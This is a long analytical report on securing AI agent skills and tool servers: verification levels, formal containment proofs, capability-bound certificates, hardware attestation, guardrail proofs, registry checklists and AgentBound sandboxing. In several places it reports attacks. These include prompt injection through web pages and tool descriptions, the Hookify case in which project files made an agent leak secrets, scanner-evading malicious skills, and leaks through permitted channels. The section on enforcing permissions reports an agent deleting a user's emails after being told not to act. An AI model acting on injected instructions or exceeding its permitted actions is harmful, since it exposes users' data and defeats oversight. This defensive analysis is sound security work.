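Metere (2026) points out in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that a signature shows who signed a skill but not how the skill behaves. Metere therefore wants the runtime, the program that runs the agent and carries out its actions, to treat every skill as untrusted until someone has verified it.

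Without verification, the safe policy is to have a person approve every action that can't be undone. But people who get many prompts soon start approving them without reading them. Verification is meant to make some of these prompts unnecessary.

Each skill would come with a signed manifest that lists its capabilities in a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files in a certain folder, contacting a certain host, starting a program or making a payment. The runtime separates reversible actions from irreversible ones. It can hold a file change in memory and roll it back, but it can't recall an email. The manifest also gives one of four verification levels:

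| Level | Evidence | When the runtime asks for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None; this is the default | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | An authorized signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the declared list |
| Tested | The same, plus a test in which the activity log matched what actually changed | As for declared, but the runtime also checks the log during use and ends the session if the check fails |
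| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for tested |

Suppose a skill declares that it sends email. While the skill is unverified, the user must approve every message. Once a signer has vouched for it, the runtime sends messages without asking and logs each one, but still stops before an undeclared payment. In another passage of the paper, the runtime refuses undeclared capabilities outright. The operator can also use a written policy, instead of a person, to answer the approval prompts.

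Most of the prompts disappear at the declared level, where the evidence is one signer's professional judgment. The two higher levels add assurance but don't remove any more prompts. A deployer who adopted this system would therefore depend heavily on their choice of signers. The runtime enforces that choice by keeping a list of trusted signers and rejecting any skill whose signer lacks the authority to grant its claimed level.

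The agent can't raise a skill's level during a session. If it tries to edit a loaded skill, the runtime treats the edit as an irreversible action, and someone must verify the changed skill again before the next session. This rule would apply to the first update of Moltbook's heartbeat skill, which replaces its own files from a website.

#### What "tested" establishes

To reach the tested level, a skill must pass a comparison of two records. The tester notes the state of a set of files before and after a run, which gives the set of observed changes, *D*. The runtime's log gives the set of actions that it approved and completed, *S*. The skill passes if

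D = S

when the tester compares the type and target of each action. A mismatch reveals a change that nobody logged, a log entry for something that never happened, or an action that affected the wrong file.

Metere tested this check in 27,000 simulated runs, a fifth of them clean and the rest with a planted fault. It was right every time, which is unsurprising because the planted faults were exactly the mismatches it looks for. In a second experiment, ten families of language models wrote 9,724 requests, about half of them adversarial. The open-source runtime caught 76.3% of the adversarial requests with no false alarms. A fuller version with a behavioral monitor caught 80.2% and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real fault, such as refusals and garbled output.

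Neither experiment measured whether a skill was safe. The check confirms that the log is accurate, but an accurate log can still record harmful actions. An email skill that sent hidden copies to an outsider would pass if the runtime had approved and logged every copy. The check also ignores content, so it would miss an agent that got approval to add one line to a file and wrote a different line. Metere acknowledges this weakness and adds that the check can't detect an agent that reads private data and sends it out through a channel the log doesn't cover.

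### A formal proof in three layers

The first paper described the formal level as an aspiration, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to reach it. The method treats a skill's scripts and the language model separately. A script is a fixed program, so software can analyze what it might do. The model's choices are unpredictable, so the method assumes the model might request anything and limits which requests the runtime carries out.

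The property to prove is called capability containment. If *D* is now the set of declared capabilities and *C* is the set of capabilities that appear in the record of a session, it requires

C ⊆ D

for every session. A skill may declare more than it uses, but it may not use anything it hasn't declared.

The paper's example is a skill that fetches web pages from example.com and summarizes them. Its manifest declares two capabilities, contacting that site and reading from a cache folder. The proof then proceeds in three layers:

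1. **Analyzing the script.** An analyzer works out the largest set of effects the script could have, without running it. Where it is unsure, it overestimates. If the script can run arbitrary text as code, the analyzer assumes it could do anything, and the skill fails. In the example, the analyzer finds that the script also writes to the cache folder. The operator adds this capability to the manifest, though rewriting the script would have worked too.
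2. **Restricting tool calls.** The runtime's function for carrying out tool calls accepts only declared capabilities. If a malicious web page persuades the model to request a payment, the runtime rejects the call before it reaches the payment service.
3. **Searching for unlogged changes.** A program called a solver looks for any sequence of up to 100 calls that would change something without a matching approved entry in the log. It finds none.

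A signer then signs the evidence, and the deployer's runtime repeats all three checks at startup. If any of them fails, the skill drops to the declared level. This is an advantage over a signed test score because the deployer doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof.

The argument's definition is flawed because it includes requests that the runtime blocked in the session record. No proof can stop a model from issuing undeclared requests, so the result can hold only for actions that the runtime carries out, which matter most.

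Metere's released software is also weaker than the method in the paper. By default, it searches scripts for known patterns instead of analyzing them fully, so it can miss an effect that no pattern covers. It also replaces the solver with a program that tries every sequence of calls. The paper describes this as practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million sequences. The web-page skill has three capabilities after the correction, plus a possible undeclared one, so the program would have to check 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 calls, a number with 61 digits.

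#### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the kinds of action that the runtime will carry out. It doesn't cover which permitted action the language model chooses or how well the model does the task. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent may follow a skill's guidance only in part, reinterpret it or take it too far. The web-page skill could pass every layer and still produce a false summary. It could also reveal private information in its reply to the user, since writing a reply requires no declared capability.

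The proof also assumes that the runtime itself works correctly. And it can't help if someone tricks the user into approving a harmful action.

A runtime that blocks every undeclared action can still allow harm through declared ones. An email skill, for example, must be able to send email, which is enough to leak a document. Metere therefore goes too far in arguing that such a runtime prevents even a model under an attacker's control from turning a malicious prompt into harmful action.

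The paper also claims that each call can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. For three capabilities, that would be two bits. But the formula counts only which capability the call uses, not what the call contains, and the address of a single permitted web request can include an entire password.

Narrow declarations make the proof more useful. A skill that can contact only example.com can leak data only to that site. A deployer would learn much less from the proof for a dice skill that declared general use of the terminal.

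### Certificates tied to a list of tools

An agent can also gain new tools after someone has approved it, while its credentials stay valid. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a capability-bound certificate to prevent this. The certificate identifies an agent and includes a hash of its complete list of skills and tools:

H = SHA-256(canonical({(sidᵢ, verᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ)}))

For each item *i* on the list, *sid* is its identifier, *ver* its version, *h* a hash of its source code and *P* its permissions. "Canonical" means the list is in a standard form. The issuer signs this hash as part of the certificate.

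When the agent asks for access to a protected resource, a verifier recalculates the hash from the agent's current list and refuses access if the two hashes differ. It also checks who issued the certificate, whether the issuer has revoked it, and whether the agent's trust level is high enough for the resource.

| Change since certification | Result |
|---|---|
| Added or removed tool | Refused |
| New version or changed source code | Refused |
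| Different permissions | Refused |
| Different model | Refused, because the certificate also names the model |
| New conversation, memory or user preference | Allowed |
| New code behind a closed-source tool with the same public description | Allowed |

The last row is a serious exception. For closed-source tools, *h* covers only the public description, so the operator of a hosted tool server could change its program without affecting the certificate.

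Harmless updates also lead to a refusal until someone issues a new certificate. Zhou estimates about 520 certificate operations a year for an agent with ten tools that update weekly. These take negligible computing, but reviewing 520 changes properly is a lot of work. Zhou suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept a range of versions. Both would save effort but weaken the protection. A certificate that accepted any 1.x release of postmark-mcp would have let in version 1.0.16, which added the hidden copies.

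The measured overhead is small. A basic certificate check takes about 97 microseconds. The full system, which also keeps a signed record of interactions, added about 10 milliseconds to a five-agent task that took about a minute. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, so the false-alarm rate is below about 3.3% with 95% confidence.

#### Who reports the list

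The comparison is only as reliable as the list the verifier receives, and a dishonest operator could present the certified list while running different tools.

Zhou partly addresses this by having a verifier run the declared model again on recorded inputs and compare the answers. If 50 randomly chosen answers all match, the verifier can be 99% confident that no more than about 9% of answers would fail the comparison. More matches lower that limit, as with clean test runs.

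This works only if the model gives similar answers when it repeats a task. Across nine models, the average similarity between repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 means identical. In a chain of agents, an agent that nobody can check also makes the output of every later agent doubtful, because the later agents may be working correctly from false input.

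*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that makes a related check before each run. It compares the agent's model, its pinned tools and a hash of its standing instructions with the approved versions, and does not start the model if anything differs. The system exists only as a simulation in which the checks run in the same process as the agent. According to the paper, signing the results would add nothing, because no separate party takes the measurements.

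### How a processor can prove what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The proof is called remote attestation. Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that ordinary signed logs can't provide this proof, because if an operator has secretly changed the software, the changed software also writes and signs the log.

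Suppose a publisher runs a dice-rolling tool server in a TEE and has released its source code. A deployer could check it like this:

1. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the program, called a measurement.
2. The deployer's software requests a d20 roll and includes a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server rolls a 14. It asks the TEE for an attestation document that contains the measurement and a hash of the request, the answer and the random number.
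4. The TEE platform signs the document with a key that the publisher can't extract.
5. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the platform's provider and that the measurement matches one calculated from the public source code. It also checks the hash of the request, answer and random number.
6. The deployer's software decides whether to accept the answer.

The random number prevents the publisher from reusing an old attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has an architecture for this process that separates three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgment. Because the roles are separate, someone other than the publisher can judge the evidence.

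Sokolov tested a similar procedure with a security chip that records a computer's startup state. The procedure accepted a valid record, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old attestation and a forged outcome. But the chip was emulated in software, and a short stand-in value represented the model, so the test shows only that the procedure can work. Sokolov also warns that attestation only shifts the deployer's trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier.

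Unlike pinning, remote attestation could still let a deployer who has read and tested the dice server's source code confirm that the publisher's computer is running that same program today.

### Benchmark results tied to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use TEEs to make evaluation results harder to fake. The method is meant for when a company doesn't want to hand over its model and an auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions. Each party encrypts its material and sends it to the TEE, which runs the test and produces an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The result then goes into a public log.

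A user can later connect to a model in another TEE, which checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. Each reply can come with an attestation that links it to the audit score. Unlike with ordinary signed results, nobody can attach the score to a different model, and the developer can't prepare the model for questions it has never seen.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a compressed version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the prototype with two ordinary setups. The accuracy figures are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

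| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor (CPU), with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor (CPU), no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the team's own prices, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU ($5.80 / $0.12). The paper gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the CPU without a TEE. The TEE roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from using a CPU. The team expects that GPUs with similar protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

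Another limitation is that a compressed model's safety score might not apply to the full model. The method can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, and the team suggests that an audit of the compressed version could replace one of the original. But the two models' MMLU scores differed by more than seven percentage points, partly because of settings other than compression.

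Schnabl and colleagues also warn that everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware would make the result more believable, but it would increase the risk to the secret model and questions, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose them.

The prototype tests a model by itself. A comparable audit of a skill would also have to measure the skill, the agent program and the tools, and the paper doesn't attempt this.

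### Proof that a safety filter ran

Many agent operators say they use a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's messages or tool calls for unsafe content. Users of a hosted agent normally can't tell whether this is true. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to prove it.

The operator puts a public program containing the guardrail into a TEE, and the hardware measures the program. The operator then loads the private agent into this program, which passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. Users can check the attestation against the public code without seeing the agent's private instructions.

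The team tried this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's servers. Verification detected every simulated attack, whether the operator had changed the guardrail, the attestation or the reply. The costs were moderate:

- The agent's replies and the guardrail's checks took 25–38% longer than without a TEE.
- Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to create and 5 milliseconds to verify.
- The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent. That is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $140 a month.

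Jin and colleagues say their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety." One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and the attestation is still valid when the guardrail misses something. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious operator can also practice getting around it. A bug in the measured program might let the private agent bypass the guardrail, so the team suggests limiting the private part to text that can't run as code.

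In their demonstration, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, the attestation covers the bot's reply but not the user's question, so a genuine attestation for the reply "No" could have come from a different conversation. The underlying model also ran on an outside service. The public code shows which service the agent contacts, but the attestation can't show what that service does.

### Whether proof of execution is worth having

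An attestation can prove that a known program ran, but not that the program behaves well. If the dice server's published code sent every user's address to an advertiser, the hardware would still produce a valid attestation for it. The deployer still has to read and test the program, and the attestation then shows that the publisher's computer is running the program the deployer checked.

The benefit of attestation therefore depends on how well the deployer can judge the program. If the program is a short dice server with public code, the deployer can learn most of what they want to know by reading the code that the attestation identifies. Attestation can also identify an exact language model, but nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its weights, so the deployer still has to rely on test results.

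#### Private code

Many hosted components don't have public code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of links between AI and cryptographic technology, explains that an operator who keeps code private can prove only that something ran as loaded. A verifier who has never seen the code can't connect the attested measurement to any useful property.

A private measurement can still help detect some changes. A deployer who tested a hosted server last month could check that its measurement is still the same, which would rule out that the measured program had been replaced. The check wouldn't rule out changes to anything the program loads after it starts, such as the private agent in Jin and colleagues' system. It also wouldn't reveal harmful code that was there all along, set to run on a certain date.

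Zero-knowledge proofs can establish a fact about data without revealing the data, but Allen and colleagues identify two obstacles to using them for attestations about components. Such a proof can show that some code has a property, but not that the server a user is talking to runs that code. Properties like "contains no known vulnerability" are also hard to express in the precise form these proofs need.

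The survey favors a different approach, in which a language model inside a TEE reads the private code and reports on it. The TEE ties the report to the code's hash, and the code never leaves the protected area. This would let users check that the running program is the one the model reviewed, but they would still depend on the model's judgment. The survey lists the model's reliability against deliberately deceptive code as an open question. Evidence from skill scanning is discouraging, since malicious skills rewritten to evade detection mostly got past a language-model scanner. A publisher who could run the audit in private might also keep revising the code until it passed.

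An attestation can also cover an agent's actions instead of its program. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on shared high-performance computers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorized job. It also looks for suspicious patterns across several agents. This is closer to what deployers want to know, and it doesn't require them to understand the agent's code. But AEGIS can check only the actions it observes, and an action can fit the authorized job and still be harmful.

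### Use in registries

None of the registries described earlier documents any use of these methods to check components. The closest connection may be to OpenClaw, whose documentation site, according to Metere, hosts the reference for the manifest format. But ClawHub's published rules for listing and auditing skills don't mention verification levels or proofs. Metere's software, enclawed, is open source, so a deployer could try it without involving a registry. Zhou's certificates have a working software kit and could fit into an optional field of an A2A agent card. Jin and colleagues have also released their code.

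Some registries use cryptography to preserve claims about agents without checking whether the claims are true. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, keeps a lasting public record of an agent's description and reputation. Allen and colleagues point out that a lasting record doesn't make the information accurate, and that a bad reputation may come too late to prevent harm.

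## Deciding what to accept and what to permit

Most deployers have to decide whether to install a component, and what it may access afterwards, on partial evidence such as a publisher's name, a scan with a few warnings and perhaps a test of their own. Restricting access limits the damage if installing the component turns out to be a mistake.

### Three published checklists

NVIDIA gives people who review skills six questions:

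1. Does the description match what the skill's executable files do?
2. Are the permissions limited to what the skill needs?
3. Does SKILL.md declare any network, shell, file, environment and tool-server access, and does the skill's purpose justify it?
4. Does the publisher explain known risks and mitigations in plain language?
5. Does the benchmark verdict show that the skill improves an agent's output?
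6. Does the signature match the released folder?

If any answer is unclear, NVIDIA considers the skill not ready for broad deployment. NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* adds duties for the publisher, such as naming an accountable owner, resolving critical and high-severity scan findings, and supplying the scan report or a link to it.

Red Hat's August guide is mainly for plugin maintainers, but it ends with a check that users can do in about five minutes. The user first looks at the repository to see whether a second person reviews changes and whether the project publishes fixed releases, a security contact and a description of the data the plugin reads and sends. The user then reads the skill files and any command that runs at the start of every session.

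Red Hat lists four warning signs in skill files: access beyond what the task needs, ways for data to leave the machine, forceful wording such as "regardless of", and instructions placed in examples or boilerplate that reviewers often skim. Legitimate skills can contain most of these, so reviewers must judge whether the skill's purpose explains them. In Red Hat's example, a skill that checks a project's configuration also reads the user's cloud credentials, which it doesn't need for that check.

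OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, covers more of a component's life cycle. Its recommendations include rejecting unsigned skills, running skills in containers, keeping an inventory of what is installed, and, in companies, having a person approve every update.

Red Hat, OWASP and NVIDIA all compare a component's access with its purpose and want deployers to pin the version. Red Hat accepts a release tag, OWASP wants a hash, and NVIDIA signs the whole folder. Red Hat relies most on people reading the text, while OWASP puts more weight on signatures and automated checks. NVIDIA also asks whether the skill is useful, which is sensible because a useless component adds risk for no benefit. OWASP's rule on unsigned skills would be hard to follow. ClawHub doesn't appear to sign skills, so a deployer who applied the rule strictly would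 reject almost everything there.

#### The evidence behind them

The three organizations have good evidence that the risks are real, but none appears to have tested whether people who use its checklist make better decisions. NVIDIA's advice comes from running a catalog of its own skills, where it always knows the publisher.

Red Hat, which calls its own check "signal-reading, not verification", draws on ordinary software practice and on demonstrations by outside researchers. In one demonstration, Pluto Security found that Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official Claude Code marketplace, passed text from a project's files to the model through a trusted channel, so a stranger's project could steer the agent. All five test files made Claude Opus 4.6 leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, because users choose whether to trust a project folder. Confirming Hookify's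 publisher and version would not have revealed this problem, which also depended on the projects people opened.

OWASP's June document, still at version 0.5, compiles studies and incidents reported by others, and it contains some errors. It says that all the malicious skills Snyk confirmed combined harmful code with harmful instructions, but Snyk's figure was 91%. Its hash-pinning example uses 67-character hashes, although SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters. The document is more useful as a list of things to consider than as a source of figures or code to copy.

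### One NVIDIA skill and its records

NVIDIA publishes more records for its skills than most publishers do, so one of them makes a good test of how much a reviewer can learn from records alone. cuOpt, its optimization software, pursues one goal at a time. The skill cuopt-multi-objective-exploration has an agent run cuOpt repeatedly to show the tradeoff between competing goals, such as cost and service level. These are the records NVIDIA published with it in June 2026:

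| Record | What a reviewer can learn | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Skill card | Purpose, license, version and type of output | Which tools and data the skill needs; which team is responsible |
| Header of SKILL.md | Version and author, the cuOpt team | Permissions, since it declares none |
| Scan summary | The skill passed the static checks with nine findings | Four of the nine findings, and the full scan report |
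| Benchmark | Both agents did better with the skill on three tasks | Results on other tasks; which models the agents used |
| Signature | Which four files NVIDIA signed, with a hash for each | Whether the instructions in those files are sound |

NVIDIA's first question is easy to answer because none of the four signed files is a script. But the skill could still do harm, because its card lists code among the skill's outputs and the agent has to run cuOpt to follow the instructions.

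The two questions about permissions have no clear answer. Other cuOpt skills explain how to run the software, so the authors may have thought that this one had nothing to declare. A reviewer can't tell from the records whether they left out the declaration for that reason or forgot it.

The card is weak on risks. It lists only one, that proposals could introduce misleading guidance into skills, and the mitigation is to review and scan the skill before deployment. Both could appear on the card of almost any skill, and the mitigation leaves the deployer to do checks that NVIDIA should already have done. The card also has a ticked box for red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave, but it doesn't describe the attempts.

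The benchmark results are more encouraging. According to the *Evaluation Report*, correctness rose by 27 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, which the PASS verdict alone wouldn't have shown. But only two of the three tasks called for the skill, and each agent tried them twice.

The same report summarizes the scan and shows the top five of its nine findings. These range from medium to low severity and concern matters like missing sections and a vague description, so the other four are probably minor too. The signed folder contains no separate scan report, though NVIDIA may have linked to one elsewhere. An automated reviewer found no proof that NVIDIA's validation had run on the latest commit, but it may have run on a system the reviewer couldn't see. NVIDIA merged the change.

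The signature's file list shows that it covers the evaluation report and the test tasks as well as the instructions. A deployer still has to verify the signature on their own copy. The signature file contains no entry from a public log, so outsiders would struggle to notice if someone misused NVIDIA's key.

The skill isn't ready for broad deployment by NVIDIA's own standard, because two of the six answers are unclear. Rejecting it for that reason would be rather strict. SKILL.md is only about 130 lines long, and a deployer could learn more from reading it about the access the skill needs than from all the other records together.

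Another cuOpt skill, for planning vehicle routes in Python, shows the opposite problem. Its *Evaluation Report* has the verdict FAIL, although both agents scored above the 50% threshold on every dimension in the single task. The likely cause is four high-severity findings about duplicated text. A medium-severity finding matters more to a deployer, because it is about an example that makes a server reachable from every network its computer is on. Someone who looked only at the verdict would reject this skill for repetitive writing, and might accept a later version that still had the network problem.

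### Running an approved catalog

An organization can avoid having every employee repeat this work by keeping its own catalog, as Trail of Bits recommends. A typical process looks like this:

1. An employee requests a component.
2. A reviewer examines it and decides what access it may have.
3. The organization copies the approved version into a private registry and signs it.
4. Employees' agents install components only from that registry.
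5. Each new version goes through review before it replaces the old one.

Signing in the third step also makes OWASP's rule workable even when the original publisher signed nothing, because the organization can reject anything that lacks its own signature.

JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes a commercial product of this kind. The private catalog appears as a marketplace inside Claude Code, and a command-line tool verifies and installs plugins for Cursor and Codex. The catalog records which machines downloaded each version. When JFrog announced the product, scanning for known vulnerabilities was still "coming soon", so a plugin could be signed and listed in the catalog without anyone having examined it. A private catalog, like a pin, also can't keep a hosted tool server's behavior from changing.

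#### Staff time and delay

JFrog describes the effort as low but gives no figures. The closest measurement comes from *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a research project on tool servers. Two of the researchers each read the code and documentation of 24 servers and wrote down what access each server needed. This took each researcher eight hours, or 20 minutes per server.

If an organization has 50 components that each release a new version every month, reviewing them at 20 minutes per release would take 200 hours a year, or about five working weeks. Many updates are small and would take less time. A first review would probably take longer, because listing the access a component needs is only part of it. Both authors also had a lot of experience with software.

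Delay is harder to estimate because it depends on the reviewers' backlog. It matters most for security fixes. OWASP cites 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could have taken over as an example of what happens when updates lag. An approved catalog therefore needs a faster route for urgent fixes. OWASP suggests that registries have two people approve emergency updates, and an organization could use the same rule.

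Slow reviews also encourage people to bypass the catalog. JFrog describes developers who copy agent commands from Slack messages or install plugins from someone's personal repository. An organization can block other sources, but employees will have less reason to evade the block if reviewers answer within a day or two.

### Enforcing permissions with AgentBound

Summer Yue, who works at Meta, asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action. According to OWASP, the agent deleted large numbers of emails before anyone stopped it. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it had permission to delete email, and the instruction not to act didn't remove that permission. A login that could only read email would have prevented the loss.

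Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to enforce limits of this kind on tool servers. It works without changes to the server's code:

1. Each server has a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network.
2. When the agent starts the server, AgentBound asks the user to make these specific by choosing, for example, a folder and a web address.
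3. AgentBound runs the server in a container that starts with no access and adds only what the user approved.
4. If the agent requests access that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.

Suppose an agent uses one server to read source code and another to fetch documentation from a website. Someone plants an instruction to overwrite the code and send it to an outside address. Even if the model follows the instruction, both actions fail because the first server can only read the code and the second can contact only the documentation site.

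#### How accurate the manifests were

Many publishers won't write manifests, so the team had language models generate them for 296 of the most popular tool servers. About 83% of the servers needed network access, 80% needed environment variables (which often hold passwords and keys), and 74% needed to read files. A list of general capabilities therefore does little to distinguish a dangerous server from an ordinary one. Most of the protection comes from the specific folder and address the user approves.

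The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from far fewer than 296 servers. The team sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and 74% got no response. Developers accepted 17 manifests as correct, rejected 4 and were still discussing 4, so the figure appears to be 17 out of the 21 manifests with a final verdict.

The team also compared the generated manifests with the handwritten ones for 48 servers. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.5%) about whether a server needed a capability. This figure overstates how well they matched, because many of those decisions are easy, such as whether a documentation server needs the camera. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched completely. But 23 of the 29 errors left out a capability that the server needed, so a mistake would usually stop a server from working properly rather than give it too much access.

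#### What it blocked and what it cost

The security tests were much smaller, covering 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight and part of the attack on another. It did not stop the other five, mainly because those attacks stayed within the permitted access. One server's tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, and AgentBound allowed this because a different server had permission to make payments. It would probably have allowed postmark-mcp's hidden copies too.

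AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine, and servers took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start. A model usually takes far longer than that to respond, so speed is not a good reason to go without limits like AgentBound's.

Consent may be the weaker part of AgentBound. One tester approved the permissions in these experiments, but ordinary users may tire of approving them, since AgentBound has to prompt them again when details such as the folder change. An organization with its own catalog could reduce this problem by having the reviewer set the fixed permissions in advance. Separately, the container installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so code that runs during installation may be able to contact any address.

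AgentBound can't confine a server that runs on its publisher's computer, and it doesn't cover skills. To limit what a skill can do, the deployer has to restrict the agent itself. OWASP recommends running the agent in a container, limiting it to named websites, and giving each skill its own narrow credentials instead of sharing the agent's keys.

### When a component changes or disappears

An update calls for a new decision, but usually a quicker one, because the reviewer can concentrate on what changed and whether the new version needs more access. OWASP's warning signs include new dependencies, changes to the publisher's account and a burst of updates after a registry outage. OWASP also recommends turning off live reloading in production, because OpenClaw can start using a changed skill without a restart. NVIDIA's evaluation reports also advise skill owners to refresh the benchmark when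 the agents that use the skill change materially.

A component can disappear from a catalog for harmless reasons. For example, NVIDIA sometimes merges several skills into one. When run interactively, NVIDIA's update command lists removed skills and offers to delete the local copies. If a registry withdraws a component without explanation, a deployer should stop using it until they know why.

For a skill confirmed as malicious, OWASP gives this checklist:

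1. Isolate the affected agents.
2. Revoke compromised credentials.
3. Check whether the attacker has reached other systems.
4. Notify the registry.
5. Update the patterns used to detect such skills.
6. Review the process that approved the skill.

To isolate the affected agents, the organization has to know where they are. OWASP recommends an inventory that records each installed skill's version, hash and date of last check. A private catalog can list the machines that downloaded a version, but it won't show copies that employees got elsewhere, so the organization may also need to search computers for files with the same hash.

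Uninstalling the skill may not be enough. OWASP describes malicious skills that write instructions into the agent's memory or identity files, which the agent keeps reading after the skill is gone. Others could leave a scheduled task on the computer. Whoever cleans up has to check for both, ideally before giving the agent new credentials, since a leftover instruction could leak those too.

The credentials to replace are all those the component could have read, not only those it was supposed to use. If a skill ran without restrictions on an ordinary laptop, that may mean every password and key saved there. The list may be much shorter for a tool server that ran in a container with access to only one folder and one key: that key and any stored in the folder.
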